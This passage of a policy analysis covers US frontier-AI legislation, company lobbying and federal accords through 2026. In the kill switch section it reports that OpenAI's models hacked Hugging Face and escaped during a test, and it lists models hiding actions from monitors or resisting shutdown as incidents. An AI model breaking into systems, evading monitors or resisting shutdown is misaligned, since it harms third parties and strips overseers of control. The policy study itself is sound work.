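Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, dropped the oversight board and the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

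Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. It said that it would prefer a federal law but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. On 11 August, OpenAI had proposed to Newsom that California treat companies as complying with state law if they had accepted European or federal frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*).

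The blogger nomadsvagabonds called this "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage" in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. The charge is partly fair, because federal agreements with AI companies were voluntary, and a company that helps write an agreement can make it easier to meet than the law it replaces. But where two sets of rules require the same thing, making a company prove it twice doesn't make anyone safer. California accepted a small part of the idea when it allowed officials to let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's.

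Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Senator Wiener's office had published praise for SB 53 from supporters such as Bruce Reed of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who called it "a triumph for transparency and trust".

Less than two weeks later, the bill led to an open disagreement inside OpenAI. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, revealed that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private communications about SB 53. The subpoena was part of OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk, and Kwon defended it as a legitimate attempt to learn who was funding the company's critics. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly objected to how the company had treated a supporter of the bill, though not to its position on the bill. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

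The first version of New York's RAISE Act was stricter than the final law. According to *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, it would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and might impose large fines on small companies, although it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training.

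In December Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the RAISE Act into something like SB 53, and she largely succeeded. The version she signed dropped the ban on release and reduced the fines. It also lacked the audit requirement legislators had passed, which was removed after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Their agreement is less significant than it would have been on the original bill, because the provisions most likely to divide them had been removed.

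### The Illinois bills on liability and audits

OpenAI and Anthropic split again in Illinois in April 2026, over liability for catastrophes. OpenAI backed SB 3444. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Under the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's code or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. This option was much like the exemption OpenAI had asked Newsom for, but it also protected developers from lawsuits.

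*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would have required published plans for public safety and child protection, created an incident reporting system, and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children. The Illinois General Assembly text also included a warning that smaller companies' models might later become dangerous and need further laws.

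OpenAI told Wired that SB 3444 would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A stronger defence is that the United States has limited nuclear plant operators' liability for accidents since 1957, because private companies would not build reactors if one disaster could ruin them. A developer may also feel that the person who uses its model to make a weapon is to blame. But the nuclear law requires operators to pay into a system that compensates victims, and SB 3444 offered victims nothing comparable.

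Liability affects which precautions a company will pay for. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. On average it prevents $20 million of damage, so a company liable for the full loss has good reason to buy it. A company with no liability saves $10 million by skipping it. Courts would often call that decision negligent, but negligence falls short of recklessness, so SB 3444 would have protected the company.

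Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, and that proving intent in an AI case would be very hard. The threshold also meant that a developer whose negligence injured 99 people could still have faced ordinary lawsuits, while one whose negligence injured 100 might have escaped them.

Liability is not enough by itself, because no company can pay for a loss larger than everything it owns, and victims of the worst disasters may not be alive to sue. These limits are a reason to supplement liability with inspections or safety rules rather than remove it.

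OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to PPC Land's April article *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, but the bill did not become law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI also supported. SB 315 passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to the law firm Akerman. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* text defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, including those from models they use only internally, and update it every year, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises. They must also give staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and send monthly updates to each employee who makes a report, according to Davis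 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Illinois will require annual outside audits starting in 2028, which neither California nor New York does. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Capitol News Illinois reported. The objection has some merit, but the auditors will mainly check whether a company follows its own framework, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe. This also limits the audits, because a company with a weak framework can pass.

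OpenAI praised the audits as a "more rigorous accountability requirement" in an opinion piece in the Daily Herald. Three months earlier, it had been defending a liability shield. Some of its researchers say they helped change the company's attitude to state laws, but OpenAI disputes that. The change also suits Lehane's plan to build a national standard state by state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that California, New York and Illinois had essentially created such a standard already.

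### The Massachusetts bill

An economic development bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026 threatened to break that pattern. It would require leading developers to undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. Reviewers would assess how dangerous the models are as well as whether the company had kept its promises, and the findings would be public. The state could not use the findings to halt AI development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

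Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent evaluations of AI models, calling it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed the evaluations, and OpenAI wrote to legislators on 18 and 19 August asking them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI had endorsed a milder version of the bill, without the independent testing or the attorney general's power to sue.

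Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work with US states, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He said inconsistent rules cause confusion without making anyone safer. OpenAI also warned that the Massachusetts reviews would delay models that help people defend against cyberattacks.

Reviews might well delay a release if a company had to finish them first, or if they took up the time of the few engineers who understand the model. But the state could not block a model because of the findings, so the reviews would be much less restrictive than the licence Altman once proposed. Lehane's other argument, that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems, is more persuasive for weapons risks, though it would be stronger if Congress had already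 required such reviews.

Frequent reviews have an advantage because a yearly check can miss whole generations of models. An auditor who visited each January, for example, would not have seen Mythos Preview or Claude Fable 5 before people began using them, because Anthropic launched them in April and June 2026.

Barry Finegold, the state senator behind the provisions, agrees that Congress should ideally regulate AI but thinks states should step in until it does. He made that case at an Axios event with Anthropic's logo on stage (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). The logo is a reminder that Anthropic also promotes the laws it likes, though it doesn't weaken Finegold's argument.

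The Massachusetts bill may run out of time. The House passed its version 148–2 without any AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers had not agreed on a common text by early December. The bill dies if they do not finish by 5 January, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. California lawmakers also took up an auditing bill in 2026.

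| Proposal | Main terms | OpenAI | Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, no unreasonably risky release | Opposed | Leaned in favour after changes | Newsom vetoed it |
| Federal moratorium (2025) | No enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years | Wanted preemption, in return for voluntary cooperation | Opposed | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
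| EU code of practice (2025) | Risk assessment and incident reports | Signed | Signed | In use |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Published framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Asked for other frameworks to count | Endorsed | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to SB 53 after changes | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Law |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Liability shield for catastrophes | Supported | Opposed | Not enacted |
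| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Published framework, annual outside audits | Supported | Supported | Law |
| Massachusetts Senate bill (2026) | Outside risk reviews every 120 days | Opposed the reviews | Supported | Undecided |

### Federal preemption after the midterms

Republicans in Congress tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again. President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that month and signed an executive order in December to promote it. Such an order cannot cancel state laws by itself. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will need votes from both parties.

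In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording could override the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress passed the draft in 2027, Illinois might have to suspend its audits before the first one.

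Lehane called the draft a productive step. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opponents in industry, civil society and the labour movement. The draft's federal testing programme would be voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for more than a voluntary programme.

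The case for a single federal law is partly about expertise and partly about fairness. Massachusetts has about 2% of the US population, yet its rules could in practice determine how companies test models that the whole country uses. Engine, a group that represents startups, argues in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that rules for the largest models also affect small companies that build products on them. States can reasonably reply that Congress keeps failing to act. In August 2026, Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* listed only one enacted law, on intimate images published without consent. States can also learn from one another. New York copied much of California's law, and Illinois then added the audits that New York had dropped.

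xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, and the US government joined the case against the state. Colorado repealed the law before it took effect and passed a narrower one, Akerman noted.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which made strong federal AI legislation much more likely, according to Hashim (2026) in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. The day after the election, he thought they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would still have to join them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the threat of a veto will lead to light rules that address the main concerns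 without holding back innovation. It could also lead to no law at all, which would leave the states in charge.

### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the performance of the best American systems, and reports followed that US officials might restrict such models. On 24 July a group of companies published Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. It had 77 signatories that day, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and SpaceX signed, as did Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026)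 called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

The signatories argued that open weights let startups and universities use advanced AI without training their own models, and let customers keep control of their data and switch suppliers. They conceded that nobody can recall a model after its release. But they wrote that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

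Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic published three days later. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and rejected a ban on American companies using Chinese ones, because criminals and hostile governments would ignore it. He declined to sign the letter because he doubted its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years.

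Both sides have good examples. When a model finds a flaw in software, the owner can often fix it within days, so giving defenders the same model helps. But nobody can make everyone immune to a pathogen that quickly. Amodei wants testing to settle the question for each kind of danger, which is better than assuming an answer.

Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips away from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The letter defended distillation as a common technique and asked for targeted action against unlawful uses, and Amodei agreed on that point.

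Amodei's testing rule would apply to open and closed models alike, but a closed model might pass because of its safeguards while an equally capable open one failed. If a closed model gives dangerous help with viruses, its developer can add filters, monitor how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters, and its developer can't monitor them. Amodei is right that he has not proposed banning open models as a category, but mandatory tests could keep the most capable ones off the market unless researchers find safeguards that users can't remove.

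Critics such as David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, see this kind of scrutiny as possible regulatory capture because it would protect companies that sell closed models. Anthropic is one of those companies and would gain from weaker open competition, but its safety argument could still be correct. A fair test would exempt less capable models, as Amodei suggests, and let people with no business stake in open or closed models decide what counts as failing.

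## How do company statements and money shape the rules?

Sacks's suspicion applies to more than open-weight models, because AI companies wrote the first version of many AI rules as voluntary promises. Lawmakers later made some of those promises compulsory.

### From promise to law

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. These included having outside experts test new models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, and publishing reports on what their models could and could not do. The companies could not be fined for breaking the commitments, which they intended to keep until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

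*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies that had made the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores partly reflect secrecy, since a company might guard its weights well without disclosing how.

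President Biden made part of this compulsory in October 2023 with an executive order that required developers of very large models to report their training and safety tests to the government. An executive order can make a promise binding within months, but the next president can revoke it in a day. President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

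Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks, to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit and announced the promises, but the companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and by 2025 METR had counted twelve companies with one.

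Companies can change the frameworks they write for themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable given the pressure to race, but it makes OpenAI's commitment to those requirements less reliable as competition increases.

California's SB 53 made such promises enforceable. Large developers must now publish a framework and follow it, or the state can fine them. New York and Illinois did much the same. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that the law would keep competition from pushing companies to drop their existing safety practices. That is a good argument for the law, although companies still decide most of what their frameworks contain.

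Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company whose framework requires monthly safety tests breaks the law if it runs only 11 in a year, while a rival whose framework requires one test a year needs to run only one. The fines are also small, so bad publicity probably worries companies more. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about every five minutes at their July 2026 rate.

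In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). If Congress adopted it, practices that companies first chose for themselves would become federal law through the states, based on an outline from one of those companies.

| Step | What the companies wrote | What governments changed | What authorities can enforce |
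|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Outside testing, protection of model weights, public reports | Biden required reports on the largest models until Trump revoked the order | Nothing in the commitments themselves |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A promise to publish a framework and hold back models with intolerable risks | No new law | Nothing in the commitments themselves |
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Their own thresholds, tests and safeguards | States later built laws on them | Nothing, until the state laws took effect |
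| State laws, 2025–26 | Frameworks that they must publish and follow | California, New York and Illinois made frameworks compulsory | Fines, sought by the state |
| White House accord, 2026 | Controls, safety teams, auditors, board oversight | No new legal duty | Nothing in the accord itself |

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

While the states passed laws, the federal government went back to voluntary promises. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about the rules. The administration kept the resulting framework private, which displeased smaller AI companies, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

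On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework. In a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. Secrecy also makes regulatory capture harder to detect, since a small company cannot object to terms it has never seen.

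Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", however capable it is. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers in the accord. A company sets controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people responsible for the other three layers.

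Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei signed it but stressed that it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text leaves room for later laws, so both men could support it while hoping for opposite outcomes. Amodei wants a law to follow, and Sacks presented the accord as a success in itself.

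The administration's task force took a sterner tone in October. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the accord had no deadlines until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.

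The companies promised less about their boards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor.

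The promises have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. A company would take a legal risk if it announced an auditor it had never hired, but probably not if it hired an undemanding one.

The minimum standards may be the most influential part. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Congress may borrow from these if it legislates. The companies would then have written the standards that the law holds them to, as they did with safety frameworks. Lawmakers could guard against this by treating the companies' standards as a minimum and asking people outside the industry what is missing.

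### Sacks's charge and Clark's answer

In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made his best-known accusation, writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said that Anthropic was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark of Anthropic called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

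Clark answered that Anthropic sells to startups and had learned from them that simple rules could help everyone if small companies were exempt. He said Anthropic would prefer a federal standard and had backed SB 53 because it was light and would produce evidence for one. He compared transparency rules to labels on food and medicine. He warned that without modest rules now, the country might later overreact, as he thought it had with nuclear power.

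Sacks's argument needs four premises:

1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI.
2. Its warnings lead lawmakers to pass rules they would not otherwise have passed.
3. Those rules burden small companies more than large ones.
4. Anthropic gains more from weaker competition than it loses by complying.

Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to prove that Anthropic exaggerates it, but there is evidence about whether people in the industry believe what they say. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Vishal Maini said that when he joined Google DeepMind, the company did not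 allow anyone to talk publicly about possible extinction, which, if true, suggests that its management did not see the subject as good advertising.

Palisade is an advocacy group and was still looking for a sceptic willing to be filmed, so its interviewees do not represent the industry. The interviews still make it hard to believe that the fear is simply a sales pitch, though it could be both sincere and exaggerated.

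Anthropic had less influence on the early state laws than Sacks suggested. The company gave SB 1047 only lukewarm support, and Clark criticised the RAISE Act. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt after SB 1047, only three weeks before Newsom signed it. Sacks's accusation is somewhat more accurate for 2026, when Anthropic promoted stricter reviews in Massachusetts.

SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts almost every startup. Relative to revenue, the burden is heavier for mid-sized developers than for the largest ones. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue at a company that earned $500 million and 0.01% at one that earned $50 billion.

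Anthropic also seems unlikely to gain much from a transparency law, because its main competitors (OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX) can all afford to comply. But it would gain from mandatory safety tests if they kept open-weight rivals off the market. Sacks's charge is therefore weak when applied to the laws that existed when he made it, and more plausible when applied to the testing rule that Amodei now proposes.

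### What research on capture has found

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, points out that regulatory capture need not involve corruption. Officials who know little about a technology ask the people who build it, and those people have interests of their own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites three features that make AI especially prone to capture: it changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

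Ball's paper also warns of capture by other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, who might press a central regulator to block AI that competes with them. He proposed letting companies choose instead to be overseen by private bodies that the government authorises. But a private body that depends on companies choosing it has a reason to be lenient.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting (influencing which problems lawmakers consider). Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control of information. Seven named companies' high status, which can make officials defer to them, and seven named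 influence over the media.

The experts mostly worried about capture that leads to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals at the expense of others. This is nearly the opposite of Sacks's worry. The counts show how many experts raised each channel, not how much influence companies have through it, and 17 people cannot represent everyone who works on AI policy. The study also came out before AI executives and investors had put large sums into super PACs.

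Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety practices such as model evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The history of the companies' safety frameworks fits this argument fairly well, but they also gave California something specific to enforce, so they helped bring about regulation as well as delay it.

Written comments on proposed rules are easier to study than private conversations, because agencies publish them. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, compared almost 1,700 comments with more than 30 US federal rules. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit businesses but not other commenters. Those rules date from 1994 to 2001 and did not concern frontier AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) has since examined how public comments bring evidence to AI regulators. Comments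 don't show what companies settle with officials in private, which is a serious gap when the government's framework is confidential.

### How to tell a sincere warning from a self-interested one

A public warning alone is poor evidence that a company is sincere, because a frightened company and a calculating one would both issue it. A company's actions are better evidence when the two would probably act differently.

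| What a company does | How to read it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warns of danger while raising money | Fits both motives | Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 |
| Supports checks that would slow its own releases | Some evidence of sincerity | Anthropic on the Massachusetts reviews |
| Supports rules that mainly burden a rival's kind of product | Fits both motives | Anthropic on tests for open-weight models |
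| Gives up revenue or delays work | Evidence of sincerity, if the cost is large and lasting | OpenAI's pause in training |
| Discourages staff from sharing warnings | Evidence against the marketing theory | Google DeepMind, by Maini's account |

Even support for a costly rule can be strategic. Anthropic had already promised to let evaluators work inside the company, so the Massachusetts reviews might cost it less than they would cost an unprepared rival. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors, such as a limit on the company with the most capable model.

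The timing of the September warnings made people suspicious. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that the two companies were seeking political influence before the midterms and money from investors. Anthropic answered, correctly, that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training. Altman also said OpenAI would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

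In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A prospectus is weaker evidence about risks than about finances, because listing everything that could go wrong helps protect a company if investors later sue.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different criticism. She thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in lethal weapons. Warnings about extinction can set the agenda in this way even if the people giving them are sincere. Lawmakers can respond by asking the companies about both extinction risk and existing harms.

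### What prompted the "kill switch" bill?

In July 2026, two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems. That same month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter appeared. The bill's timing can be used to test whether these well-known events prompted it.

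| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The Commerce Department uses export law to make Anthropic suspend two models |
| 13 July | Date printed on the text of the bill |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the bill |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* appears |

The letter cannot have prompted the bill, which came five days earlier. Nor can OpenAI's disclosure of the hack be why the sponsors wrote the bill, unless they had heard about the incident privately, because the text existed eight days before the disclosure. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after the disclosure, and Lieu cited the hack as a reason to act.

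The wording of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also suggests that it was not drafted in response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The bill lets the government step in only for incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack happened during a test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models escaped, but someone drafting a law in response to the attack would hardly have left that question open.

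Anthropic's suspension is a more likely cause of the bill. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. Their bill would give the government a clear power to do this, and its text is dated after the suspension. That doesn't prove the suspension caused the bill, and Moran had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents in June. The hack probably affected how much attention the kill switch bill received. In August, Lieu said further hacks made it urgent to pass the bill that year, according to CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

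The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The sponsors say companies would also have to be able to throttle, or slow down, a model, but the bill's text only tells the department to consider requiring such gradual measures.

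After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. Such incidents include a model concealing its actions from monitors, resisting being shut down, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours. It would have to obey in the meantime but could go to court afterwards.

Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so paying for a while might be cheaper than switching off its main product. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which would probably worry the company more.

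The sponsors' list of supporters includes only advocacy groups. A serious objection is that foreign governments are already wary of Washington's control over models their people use. The day before the sponsors introduced a bill with "kill switch" in its title, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. The power might still be worth having, but Congress would need to consider what happens to a foreign hospital when an American official switches off its software.

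### Words and spending

Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns for a single national framework for AI and against strict state laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its major donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg and Anna Brockman. The Brockmans gave $25 million that year and planned to give the same amount again, but Greg Brockman dropped the second donation after OpenAI researchers openly criticised the group, as Curi reported.

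In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature. A month later, OpenAI welcomed the final version of that law. The company can fairly say that the money its president gave Leading the Future was his own, but a state legislator considering a similar bill would still have noticed that the group targeted Bores.

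Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helps lead it and is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the kill switch bill and wrote to Trump about the secret framework. This connection doesn't mean that Anthropic directs those efforts, but it is relevant when both organisations call for the same rules.

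Meta focused on the states, and by early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to groups that back candidates friendly to the AI industry. That and the money Leading the Future raised in 2025 came to about $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. These are early figures, and Public First Action has other donors, so the ratio reflects what these donors were willing to commit, not what each side finally spent.

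Anthropic's and Meta's donations match what the companies say. Anthropic calls for stricter rules and funds candidates who support them, while Meta opposed SB 1047, refused to sign the European code, and funds candidates who are unlikely to regulate it. By contrast, OpenAI's statements on state laws conflicted with its president's donations until he stopped donating. These patterns don't show which companies are sincere, since a company can spend a great deal on a position that is also profitable.

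The group with the most money did not get the best results. After the November midterms, Hashim judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. He also thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won by wide margins for many reasons, so a group that backed more of them would look successful even if its advertising had changed nothing. Election results also don't reflect the bills that legislators never wrote because they feared becoming a target.

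### Changing positions and planning for a catastrophe

Officials in Washington complain that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another, according to Curi's unnamed sources. The public record supports the complaint. OpenAI reversed its position on licensing, went from supporting a liability shield to supporting compulsory audits in Illinois, and backed an auditing bill in California only at the last moment.

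OpenAI says its positions follow what it sees in its technology. A company should change its mind when the evidence changes, and models that hack other companies are new evidence. But OpenAI rarely says which finding changed which position. If it did, lawmakers could judge whether that finding should change their minds too. The officials are in a weak position to complain, since the Trump administration abolished one safety review and created another 17 months later.

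On 9 October Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were quietly planning for a possible backlash from voters and politicians after an AI disaster. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Herbst, citing Decrypt's account of the report, said the companies were rehearsing the worst cases and hurrying to educate members of Congress. The executives believed that no regulation could pass at the time, but they wanted to shape the rules politicians would turn to after a disaster.

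OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The account relies on unnamed sources and Herbst heard it second-hand, so some details may be inaccurate.

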